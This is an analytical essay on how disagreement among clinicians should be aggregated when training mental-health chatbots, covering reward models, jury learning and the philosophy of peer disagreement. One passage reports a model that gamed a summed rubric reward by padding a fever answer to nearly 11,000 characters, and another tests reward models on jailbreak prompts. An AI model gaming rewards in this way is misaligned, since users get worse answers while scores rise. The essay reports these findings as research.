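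The choice of LLM grader also affects the trained model, even when the rubric stays the same. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on medical questions with five different graders. Its HealthBench score was 0.257 before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 afterwards, depending on the grader. Training on the average of two graders' scores produced 0.307, between the results for those two graders separately (0.296 and 0.338).

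Training worked better when Liu and colleagues ignored responses on which the two graders strongly disagreed. The model learns from the difference between each response's reward and the average reward for the same question, so they gave each disputed response that average, and the model learned nothing from it. This affected only about 5% of responses and raised the score to 0.347. A version with a different pair of graders, which also gave more weight to the more confident grader, reached 0.364. One grader in that pair, GPT-4o-mini, also marked the final test, which may have raised the score.

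Ignoring disputed responses makes sense when a grader has made a mistake. But if the graders represented two clinical traditions, the chatbot would get no direct guidance on the questions that divide them, and would probably keep answering those questions as it did before.

Adding up points causes a different problem, because a chatbot can make up for failing an important criterion by meeting several easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a model on a weighted sum of these points. The model's score on HealthBench's case-specific rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physician-consensus criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0, according to an LLM grader. Told "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. When the researchers grouped related criteria and gave credit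 only if a response met every criterion in a group, the consensus score recovered to 36.8.

A weighted sum could reward padding in the same way when clinicians disagree. If clinicians from one tradition add points for suggesting that the user involve their family, and those from another add points for protecting the user's privacy, a chatbot can earn both by writing a paragraph on each. Clinicians from both traditions may think this doesn't help a frightened 19-year-old.

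Zhu and colleagues avoid some of these disputes by keeping a criterion only if three language models propose it. On the hardest HealthBench questions, a model trained on their consensus criteria scored 32.7, compared with 23.6 to 26.0 for models trained on criteria from a single language model. The benchmark can't show whether the discarded criteria included some that mattered in a particular clinical tradition.

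### Predicting a range of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer instead of one score. One version predicts an average and a variance. Another predicts a probability for each of several possible scores, so it can represent an answer that some raters love and others reject.

The researchers tested this on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They used jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. A standard reward model scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. The second version did so 32% of the time when the researchers used its average score, but only 13% of the time when they used the bottom 1% of its predicted range. It recognised helpful answers about as accurately as the standard model (66% compared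 with 68%).

Using the bottom of the range works like a veto, because an answer does well only if hardly any raters would reject it. The method needs no record of who made each choice. But it can't show whether a wide range comes from different clinical traditions, vague instructions or missing facts about the user.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a set of reward models whose votes split in the same proportions as the raters' choices, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. If 58% of clinicians prefer $x$ to $y$, models with about 58% of the weight should also prefer $x$. Five equally weighted models could get close, with three preferring $x$ and two preferring $y$. The researchers add models one at a time and train each on the errors that remain. They prove that a small set can be accurate on average, although finding a perfect one is computationally hard.

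This method doesn't need raters' identities either, but estimating the shares requires several raters for each pair of answers. Many combinations of viewpoints would produce the same shares, so a model in the set may not correspond to any real clinical tradition. Halpern and colleagues also show that a developer can remove the models that disagree most with the population without losing much accuracy. That could remove a reckless view or the only model that reflects a danger most clinicians overlook.

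### Rewards for separate groups

If the developer knows which tradition each clinician belongs to, it can train a separate reward model for each tradition. In the first example, one model would have a gap of 2.2 and the other a gap of −2.2. But each group then needs enough data of its own, and people belong to several groups at once. Ten overlapping groups, such as countries and professions, can form up to 1,024 combinations.

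In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train one system that adapts its answers to the groups a user belongs to, rather than a separate model for every combination of groups. The system aims to ensure that no group's members would, on average, much prefer any fixed mix of answers. One comparison per person is enough, but small groups require a larger sample. To get the same accuracy for a group that makes up 10% of the raters as for all raters together, a developer needs about ten times as many people.

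The method's first test used people's ratings of four coffees. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. A second test used ratings that a language model generated for six answers to one question.

Group labels help only if they correspond to how people's preferences differ. Brodkey and colleagues proved that distortion approaches 1 when nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite answer that the system can give. If the labels are unrelated to preferences, the worst case is no better than with one policy for everyone. Cultural zones explained only about 5% of the differences in strictness among lay raters, so a clinician's country might be a poor label.

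Clinicians also rate answers for other people, unlike coffee drinkers, who rate coffee for themselves. A coffee drinker can be given the coffee that similar people like, but knowing a clinician's tradition doesn't tell the developer which users should get answers that follow it.

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses a separate reward for each group to train one chatbot for everyone. It tries to make the reward of the worst-off group as high as possible. In the earlier example, each tradition gives its own favourite 2.2, the other's favourite 0 and the compromise $z$ 1.8. The method would choose $z$ whichever tradition was larger.

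The result depends on how the developer lines up the two sets of scores. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so adding 5 to all of the first tradition's scores doesn't change any predicted choice. But it would make the second tradition the worst off whatever the chatbot wrote, so the method would choose $y$. The developer needs a common scale before comparing groups, and the anchor responses described earlier are one way to get it.

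### Juries of modelled raters

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, models each rater separately. The developer then explicitly chooses whose judgment counts by selecting a jury, for example six clinicians from each of two traditions, and combines the jurors' predicted ratings.

It leaves open how to combine the ratings. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules with one adjustable number, $\alpha$:

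$$w^{1-\alpha} = \frac{y_1^{1-\alpha} + y_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + y_k^{1-\alpha}}{k}$$

Here $w$ is the combined rating, and $y_1$ to $y_k$ are the ratings of the $k$ jurors. At $\alpha = 1$, where the formula doesn't work, the rule uses the geometric mean. For the earlier panel, on which six clinicians rated the answer 8 and three rated it 2, the results are:

| $\alpha$ | Combined rating |
|---|---|
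| 0 (ordinary mean) | 6.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 |
| Infinity (lowest rating) | 2.0 |

A larger $\alpha$ gives more influence to the jurors who object.

Modelling individuals accurately can take a lot of data from each of them. Jafari and colleagues' dataset has many ratings from each of its three American-trained psychiatrists, but a developer couldn't use it to predict how a psychiatrist from Lahore would rate a response. Asking a language model to simulate that psychiatrist would be risky, since Saakyan and colleagues found that models couldn't reliably stand in for lay raters from different cultures.

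### Stating the place or the standard

A simpler option is to give the reward model or the chatbot the user's location or the standard of care to apply. This works well for local facts, such as crisis line numbers.

When experts disagree because their standards differ, a country label may only produce a stereotype. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, stress that a model can change its answers when told about a group without getting closer to what the group thinks. Their test compares the model's ordinary and adapted answers with answers from real members of the group. The adapted answers should be closer to the members' answers, and they should hardly differ from the ordinary ones on questions where groups agree.

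A reward model can match raters' overall preferences and still get each group's preferences wrong. In one example, two groups are the same size, and 80% of the first and 20% of the second choose option A. A model that predicted 20% for the first group and 80% for the second would still match the overall figure of 50%. To test a chatbot that adapts to clinical traditions, a developer therefore needs separate judgments from clinicians in each tradition, on cases left out of training.

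### Whose judgments did the experiments use?

Clinicians had little direct part in the recent training experiments described here:

| Study | Who judged responses during training | What clinicians contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Brodkey and colleagues | Coffee drinkers in one test, a language model in the other | Nothing |
| Liu and colleagues | LLM graders | Rubrics for the final medical test |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | An LLM grader | Criteria for the final medical test |
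| Zhu and colleagues | An LLM grader | Two medical experts rated how relevant the criteria were |
| Gunjal and colleagues | An LLM grader | Rubrics for training, in one comparison |

In that comparison, Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations with the physicians' own rubrics. The model scored 34.8% on other HealthBench conversations. A model trained on rubrics that an LLM wrote with access to a reference answer scored 35.9%, and one trained on LLM rubrics written without a reference answer scored 32.0%. Physicians' rubrics can therefore train a chatbot about as well as good synthetic ones, at least by this benchmark. But the experiment used only one rubric per conversation, so it couldn't show what happens when physicians would write different rubrics for the same conversation.

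None of these five studies trained a model on clinicians' conflicting choices and then compared ways of handling the conflict. Their results are evidence about the methods, but we can only infer that the methods would work as well for clinicians.

### Three aims, and a user who may be in danger

The methods also serve different aims. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to reflect a range of views:

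| Aim | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Presents all the reasonable answers |
| Steerable pluralism | Follows a particular view when asked to |
| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would |

A set of reward models like Halpern and colleagues' could support any of these. The developer would train a chatbot on each reward model, then either combine the chatbots' answers, pick the chatbot that fits the user's stated view, or pick one at random according to the weights.

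Distributional pluralism is useful for predicting how a panel of clinicians would vote, but it's a poor way to answer someone who may be in danger, because she could get one piece of advice or its opposite by chance. Sorensen and colleagues themselves warn that a common opinion can be harmful, and that randomness is unsuitable where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

Overton pluralism is of limited use in a crisis. Its definition distinguishes questions with a correct answer, which people can verify or overwhelmingly agree on, from questions with several reasonable answers. A user who has just taken an overdose needs to be told to get emergency help, and a survey of opinions would delay her. Whether the 19-year-old should tell her parents has several reasonable answers, so a chatbot could briefly explain why some people find telling their parents helpful and others prefer to start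 with a counsellor.

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several reasonable perspectives, where an earlier system needed a group of models and another to merge their outputs. Which perspectives count as reasonable still depends on whom the developer asks. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found none that met their criteria for testing this kind of pluralism against the views of a particular country or subgroup.

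Steerable pluralism makes sense for the disputed part of the answer if the user does the steering. The 19-year-old has already said she is afraid of her parents finding out, which is more useful to the chatbot than her nationality would be. If she adds that her father is violent, the chatbot should stop suggesting that she tell him and help her think of someone else. But if she asks it never to mention crisis lines again and then says she has taken an overdose, it should still tell her to call an ambulance.

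## Does averaging expert judgments erase legitimate differences?

Users can steer a chatbot only if its training has left more than one answer available. Jafari and colleagues fear that averaging removes the alternatives. They conclude that aggregated labels "effectively erase grounded professional philosophies". The argument behind this claim has four premises:

1. Some disagreement remains after raters share the facts, use clear criteria and discuss the case.
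2. Some of what remains comes from defensible standards of care.
3. Averaging produces a verdict that follows none of those standards.
4. A system shouldn't impose such a verdict on people when it could do otherwise.

If all four claims are true, developers shouldn't average judgments that rest on different defensible standards, provided they have a workable alternative. The argument succeeds for some disagreements, including the one about the 19-year-old's parents, but for far fewer than the psychiatrists' low agreement might suggest.

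### Does any disagreement remain?

Jafari and colleagues call their study an "existence proof" of disagreement that aggregation can't resolve. The study can't quite prove that, because the psychiatrists knew little about the users, worked with a loosely worded scale and rated each response only once. A full test would remove all of these causes of disagreement and measure the disagreement that remained, which none of the studies of AI answers described above did.

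*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) cites a study in which experts identifying Parkinson's disease disagreed in more than half of cases, and group deliberation didn't eliminate the disagreement. A patient either has Parkinson's or doesn't, so disagreement can outlast discussion because the evidence is hard to read, even when everyone has the same values.

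Clear criteria can also hide disagreement without resolving it. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, studied how people label the relationship between two terms in a sentence, such as a drug and a disease. They found that more precise guidelines raised agreement but not quality, because raters had to make choices they might not believe were right. Under one set of guidelines, raters had to treat geographic relations as static, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky leaving the nation's capital counted as placing her in it. Raters who followed this rule would all choose the same label, even though many of them would think it was wrong.

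The first premise is probably true, but nobody knows how much disagreement it applies to. In the invented panel, the 20 clinicians split evenly, but only two of them held a different standard.

### When is a standard defensible?

The American political philosopher John Rawls argued that we should expect lasting disagreement about religion, morality and the good life wherever people are free to think for themselves. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), he calls this "the fact of reasonable pluralism". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains his idea that such disagreement arises even when people reason normally in reasonably good conditions, and not only from irrationality, prejudice or self-interest.

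Rawls attributed reasonable disagreement to the "burdens of judgment", the difficulties that even careful people face in reaching a judgment. Most of them apply to the 19-year-old's case. The evidence on telling parents is thin. Clinicians who agree that safety and privacy both matter can weigh them differently. The word "safe" is also vague. And a clinician who has seen families rescue patients will read her message differently from one who has seen families punish them.

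Rawls was writing about constitutions and basic justice. He didn't apply public reason to all ordinary legislation, let alone to a company's product, and philosophers have criticised his account of the burdens of judgment. But the argument about averaging depends only on his explanation of why careful people disagree, not on his whole theory of legitimate government.

That explanation doesn't show that any particular standard is a good one, since experts can be trained in a poor standard and apply it consistently. New York psychiatrists in the 1950s sincerely held a very broad idea of schizophrenia, which they had learned from respected teachers, and their profession later abandoned it.

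A better test is whether a clinician could justify the standard to the patient by appealing to her own interests, and would revise it if patients did badly under it. Both positions on involving the 19-year-old's parents can pass this test. One clinician could tell her that people who love her can keep her safe tonight. Another could say that she is more likely to keep seeking help if she controls who knows.

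### Should a clinician change her mind when an equal disagrees?

A clinician might not be justified in having much confidence in a standard, even a defensible one, after learning that equally competent colleagues reject it. Philosophers call this the problem of peer disagreement. If peers should move towards each other's views, the average of their ratings might be closer than any single rating to what they should all believe.

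Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. A peer is someone you would consider equally likely to be right if the two of you disagreed. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races. If you could be 70% confident of being right each time you disagreed, you would eventually become sure that you were the better judge without ever seeing the official results, which Elga considers absurd.

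In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly argues that splitting the difference gives too little weight to the original evidence. Suppose one person is 80% confident of a claim, another is 20% confident, and the evidence supports 20%. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%, although the second person had read the evidence correctly. If the evidence supports 30% but they start at 70% and 90%, they settle on 80%, and each seems to confirm the other's mistake. Clinicians on a panel who share a bad habit could also seem to confirm one another's mistakes.

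Kelly accepts that splitting the difference can be reasonable for an outsider who knows only the two opinions. A developer who collects scores without reasons chooses to be in that position. Asking clinicians to explain their ratings costs more, but it lets the developer assess their reasons as well as tally their scores.

In *Disagreement as Evidence*, Christensen is closer to Elga but points out that taking a colleague seriously doesn't always mean averaging. Suppose a doctor is 97% confident in a dose, and an equally qualified colleague independently arrives at 96%. The average is 96.5%, but the doctor should become more than 97% confident, because her colleague's judgment supports her own. If the two judgments are statistically independent and the dose started with a 50% chance of being right, the odds multiply to about 776 to 1, or 99.9%.

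These examples all have a correct answer. In *More Hope for Conciliationism*, Justin (2025) defends moving towards one's peers' views, but only when the parties can't both be accurate. Clinicians who make different forecasts about the 19-year-old's safety can't both be accurate, and each should take the other's forecast seriously. It is less clear that this condition holds when they disagree about who should decide whether her parents know.

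Elga gives another reason why that dispute is different. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and many related questions, such as whether people have souls. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of those questions, so she doesn't consider Beth a peer on abortion, however intelligent Beth is. Clinicians who disagree about involving families may similarly disagree about what grown children owe their parents and whom an illness concerns. Christensen doubts that this fully solves the problem, because Ann may still have reason to trust Beth's judgment if she thinks honesty, intelligence and knowledge of the arguments lead people to the right answer.

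Christensen's doubt gives clinicians reason to be humble about their standards, but it doesn't justify averaging their judgments. In one of his examples, two friends work out their equal shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Both have been right equally often, so each should consider the two answers about equally likely, but neither should conclude that the share is $44. Similarly, a clinician who becomes unsure whether to involve the parents has no new reason to think that involving them half-heartedly is best.

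### Does the average follow anyone's standard?

It often shouldn't matter whether an aggregated label matches any rater's judgments. Cabitza and colleagues describe a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images and none agreed with the majority on more than 89% of them. They take this to show that majority labels represent few of the raters well. But suppose each radiologist is independently right 85% of the time on a yes-or-no question. Each would differ from the majority on about 15% of images, yet the majority would be right about 99.9% of the time, which is excellent if the aim is to find a tumour.

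If the aim is to apply a standard of care, it matters more, although a single score may not reveal the problem. The three psychiatrists' overall averages in the study by Jafari and colleagues have a mean of 3.86, which is close to psychiatrist B's 3.76. And when a panel splits on whether an answer should pass, either verdict will match somebody's. The difference appears when we compare verdicts on several answers. These ratings from two clinicians are invented, and an answer needs a 6 to pass:

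| Answer to the 19-year-old | First clinician | Second clinician | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urges her to tell her family | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Leaves her family out | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Tells her to "reach out to people who care" | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Each clinician would pass two of the three answers. Only the vague answer has a passing mean score, so averaging matches neither clinician's standard, and a chatbot trained on the mean scores would learn to give vague answers.

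However, the third answer could have earned the same ratings by asking her whom she would feel safe telling. The answer with the highest mean would then have been a thoughtful one that both clinicians accept. An average rating can't show whether an answer reconciles their views or is just a platitude that nobody minds, so someone has to read the answers.

### The case for averaging

The best-known argument for averaging is that independent errors cancel out. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski recalls a livestock competition in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Kucharski adds that averaging worked because the ox had a weight that anyone could check, whereas people labelling the emotion in a sentence have no comparable fact to estimate.

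Clinicians' ratings combine both kinds of judgment. Even clinicians who share a standard make mistakes, and averaging their ratings removes some of them. This supports averaging within a group that shares a standard, but not across groups with different standards.

Another defence is that a developer who keeps every rating still has to decide what the 19-year-old reads. Cabitza and colleagues allow for this. Under what they call weak perspectivism, researchers gather many views and then reduce them to one label, perhaps through a meeting in which everyone can speak. Under strong perspectivism, they keep the different labels throughout training or evaluation. The strong version preserves more information, but the developer still needs a rule for choosing a reply.

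Averaging can be fair to minorities. Suppose 60% of clinicians mildly dislike a criterion that rewards asking permission before mentioning the family, and give it −1 point. The other 40% consider it essential and give it +5. The average is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 5, or +1.4, so the criterion stays, whereas a majority vote would remove it. Both groups might reasonably prefer a known compromise to a rubric written entirely by the other side. But averaging rewards people who exaggerate, and the compromise is known only if the developer publishes the rule.

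Whether a chatbot "imposes" anything is also debatable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charles Larmore and others defend public reason by arguing that we fail to respect people when we coerce them for reasons they couldn't reasonably accept. A chatbot can't coerce the 19-year-old, who is free to ignore its advice. But she never sees the answers that training made unlikely, and late at night she may have nobody else to ask. Jafari and colleagues add that the choice of rule affects which errors the system makes and which patients bear the risk.

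A developer can therefore justify some compromises, but it must explain how it reached them, and it should let a user choose differently when the choice mainly affects that user.

### Who is missing from the panel?

Preserving clinicians' disagreements doesn't ensure that patients have a say. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) asked 19 social workers, therapists and other practitioners to assess chatbots' replies to young people in difficult situations. They treat the practitioners' opinions as one perspective among several, because clinical intuition is "contested and culturally situated". Parents aren't a reliable substitute for young people either, as Cha and colleagues cite research suggesting that parents and children may want different things from AI, for instance on privacy.

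Jafari and colleagues would also consult patients, caregivers, peer supporters and community health workers, and they expect this to increase disagreement. Clinicians usually know more than patients about what tends to happen after someone discloses suicidal thoughts, but they have no special authority on how much privacy a particular patient should give up to be a little safer.

### Why not use each country's standard?

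If a developer tried to respect different traditions by giving users in each country the standard that most local clinicians prefer, it would impose many standards instead of one. In the Los Angeles survey about telling patients that a cancer had spread, 47% of Korean Americans wanted the doctor to tell them. A chatbot that withheld such news from all Korean Americans would go against the wishes of nearly half of them.

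Migrants would be especially hard to classify. If the 19-year-old grew up in Lahore and now lives in Toronto, her location, language and family background could each suggest a different standard. People who reject the customs they grew up with would fare even worse. A young woman who turns to a chatbot because she can't discuss her family with anyone nearby has particular reason not to want advice based on common local views.

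Country remains useful for local facts, but the user's own words are better evidence of what she wants.

### What should everyone get?

Some disagreements are too dangerous to leave to local preference or to the user. For these, a common minimum standard would apply to every user, whichever tradition the raters come from. It could require the AI to direct people to urgent help when someone's life is in danger, and forbid it from encouraging suicide or helping someone abuse another person.

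Rawls's idea of public reason suggests a way to justify such a list. The test is whether people with very different values would each have reason to accept a rule, even if some don't yet agree to it. Most people have reason to want a warning that could save their lives, whatever they think about families or privacy. The case for a rule is strongest when breaking it could cause irreversible harm.

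Aroyo and Welty's view of truth is too relativist to support a minimum of this kind. They claim that outside mathematics "truth is entirely relative" and closely tied to agreement. If so, a panel that unanimously approved of an abusive practice couldn't be wrong about it. Their method is less permissive than this claim, since it labels a worker "low quality" for consistently disagreeing with the crowd and with nearly every other worker. That helps remove spam, but it could also remove the only clinician who recognises a danger.

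A carelessly worded minimum standard can favour one tradition. For example, "Always advise calling the police" would be a poor rule in a country that prosecutes people for attempting suicide. "Give a route to urgent help that doesn't create a greater danger" protects the same interest and allows for local conditions.

### Telling the family

All four premises are plausible for the advice to the 19-year-old. Some clinicians would probably still disagree with the same facts in front of them, both sides can justify their position to her, and averaging can favour an answer that neither side would choose. The chatbot could instead ask her whom she would feel safe telling.

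A clinician who puts the family first could object that asking her isn't neutral, because it already accepts that she decides. That objection is largely right, and no wording avoids the problem completely. The better defence is that the chatbot can't assess her parents, and she is the only person in the conversation who knows them. The chatbot can still explain how a supportive relative could help, and help her plan what to say. Clinicians who want to negotiate the family's role with the patient could accept much of this approach, even if they would press her harder in person.

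### Reminding users that they are talking to an AI

The argument is much weaker for disclaimers. The psychiatrists disagreed about them partly because they interpreted the same scale differently, and separate criteria for the disclaimer and the referral might have removed most of the disagreement.

Some of the disagreement could remain, because psychiatrist C wanted an explicit reminder and psychiatrist B worried about cold replies. Jafari and colleagues also warn that strict boundaries could alienate people who depend on accessible support, while loose ones could confuse them about the chatbot's role.

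A rule requiring a permanent on-screen label, and a brief reminder when the user seems to treat the chatbot as a therapist, can meet most of these concerns with little effort and keep the reply warm. Psychiatrist A might find the reminder unnecessary but would have little reason to call it harmful. Adopting this rule for everyone wouldn't erase a way of practising medicine. Averaging is still a bad way to reach it, because a developer can't tell from a score of 3 where to put the label.

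### Chaining a relative with psychosis

Suppose a man writes that his brother hears voices and keeps running into traffic, and asks how to chain him safely at home. In 2020 Human Rights Watch reported that families or institutions shackled people with mental health conditions in about 60 countries. A rater who has worked where shackling is common might give some credit to an answer that explains how to chain the brother without injuring him.

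Much of the disagreement would probably disappear if help were available. *Pasung* (Minas and Diatri, 2008) describes 15 people restrained or confined on an Indonesian island, some for as long as 21 years. Once basic mental health services arrived, most received treatment and went free. Their families had been responding at least partly to a local lack of care.

If a rater still approved of chaining where treatment was available, the standard would fail the defensibility test, because the rater couldn't explain to the brother how years in chains served his interests. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities prohibits cruel and degrading treatment and requires governments to protect disabled people from abuse inside and outside the home.

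In this case, averaging gives an indefensible view too much influence. If seven clinicians rate the answer 1 and three rate it 8, the mean is 3.1, and the answer could outscore a useless but harmless reply. A veto is better than averaging, and letting the user choose wouldn't solve the problem, because the brother would bear the consequences and he isn't in the conversation.

Human rights bodies can't settle every question about coercion, however. The committee that monitors the disability convention opposes all involuntary psychiatric detention, while the UN Human Rights Committee accepts it as a last resort to prevent serious harm. A common minimum standard can prohibit chaining people without resolving this disagreement.

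Refusing to answer would also be a mistake. Cha and colleagues point out that a refusal can become one more barrier for a young person already reluctant to seek help, and the same could be true of a desperate brother. A good answer would explain why chaining is dangerous, suggest ways to keep him away from the road tonight, and help find the nearest treatment.

### How good are the proposed alternatives?

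Jafari and colleagues recommend that every evaluation report its inter-rater reliability, and that developers disclose which expert perspectives shaped a system and acknowledge that others exist. Both steps take little effort and are worthwhile even if one rejects the argument against averaging. The disclosure should include the aggregation rule, because readers can't tell from "we consulted psychiatrists" how disagreements among the psychiatrists were handled.

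They also make four more ambitious recommendations. One is to measure agreement separately on each dimension and average ratings only where agreement is adequate. This is a sensible first check, but none of their own eight scales would pass it for a single rater. On the best scale, active listening, even the average of all three psychiatrists' ratings had a reliability of only 0.56, or "fair". Low reliability also doesn't show why raters disagree, so a developer could mistake a badly worded scale for a clash of values. Where agreement is high, a developer could mistake the shared view of three similar psychiatrists for the truth.

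Another recommendation is to have experts state their clinical framework before they start, so that the developer can label each rating with it. Unlike country labels, these labels describe how the person claims to practise, but they may not predict ratings well. Psychiatrist A's stated framework put safety first, yet A was the most lenient of the three on boundaries. A developer looking for a strict judge of boundaries could easily have chosen the wrong person from their descriptions. Researchers should check whether stated frameworks predict ratings of new cases before anyone builds a system on them.

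Jafari and colleagues also want strong disagreement to trigger human review or more conservative behaviour. This works well before release, when a team can discuss the disputed answers, but it is harder in live conversations. OpenAI estimates that 150,000 of every 100 million weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. "Conservative" is also ambiguous when clinicians disagree about which answer is safer. Jafari and colleagues warn that escalating too readily can cut off people who have little other support.

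Their last recommendation is to give more weight to experts whose approach suits the product, such as clinicians with a suitable philosophy for a crisis line. This is reasonable when the product's purpose is clear. For general chatbots, they acknowledge that the system can't tell whether the next user is curious or in danger, and they leave switching frameworks during a conversation to future research. In many cases the chatbot could ask, but if someone may be in immediate danger, it should give urgent help without waiting for an answer.

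### Who may choose the standard?

No group has a good claim to decide everything. Clinicians are best placed to predict how an answer will affect people, and users have the strongest claim to decide matters that mainly affect them. Governments can set an enforceable minimum standard, but some punish people for attempting suicide. Developers are responsible for what they sell, but they have a financial interest in keeping users and avoiding lawsuits.

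In practice, developers make most of the choices. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, divides authority in a way that fits much of the argument above. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it does, but they can't stop it from directing users to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk. Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Users can tell it to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, as long as there are no signs of risk.

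These rules amount to a common minimum, with some behavior beyond it that users can adjust. Under the constitution, Claude should also act, where feasible, in ways that a very wide range of people could reasonably accept, which is close to Rawls's idea. But Anthropic decided what the minimum would contain and how much users could change. People who disagree can stop using Claude but have no vote on its rules.

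The constitution generally relies on judgment rather than detailed rules, so Claude must judge whether to suggest that an adult tell her parents about suicidal thoughts. A model acquires that judgment in training, and if a developer trains it on clinicians' averaged ratings, the people who recruited the clinicians and chose the averaging formula help set the standard, perhaps without realising it.
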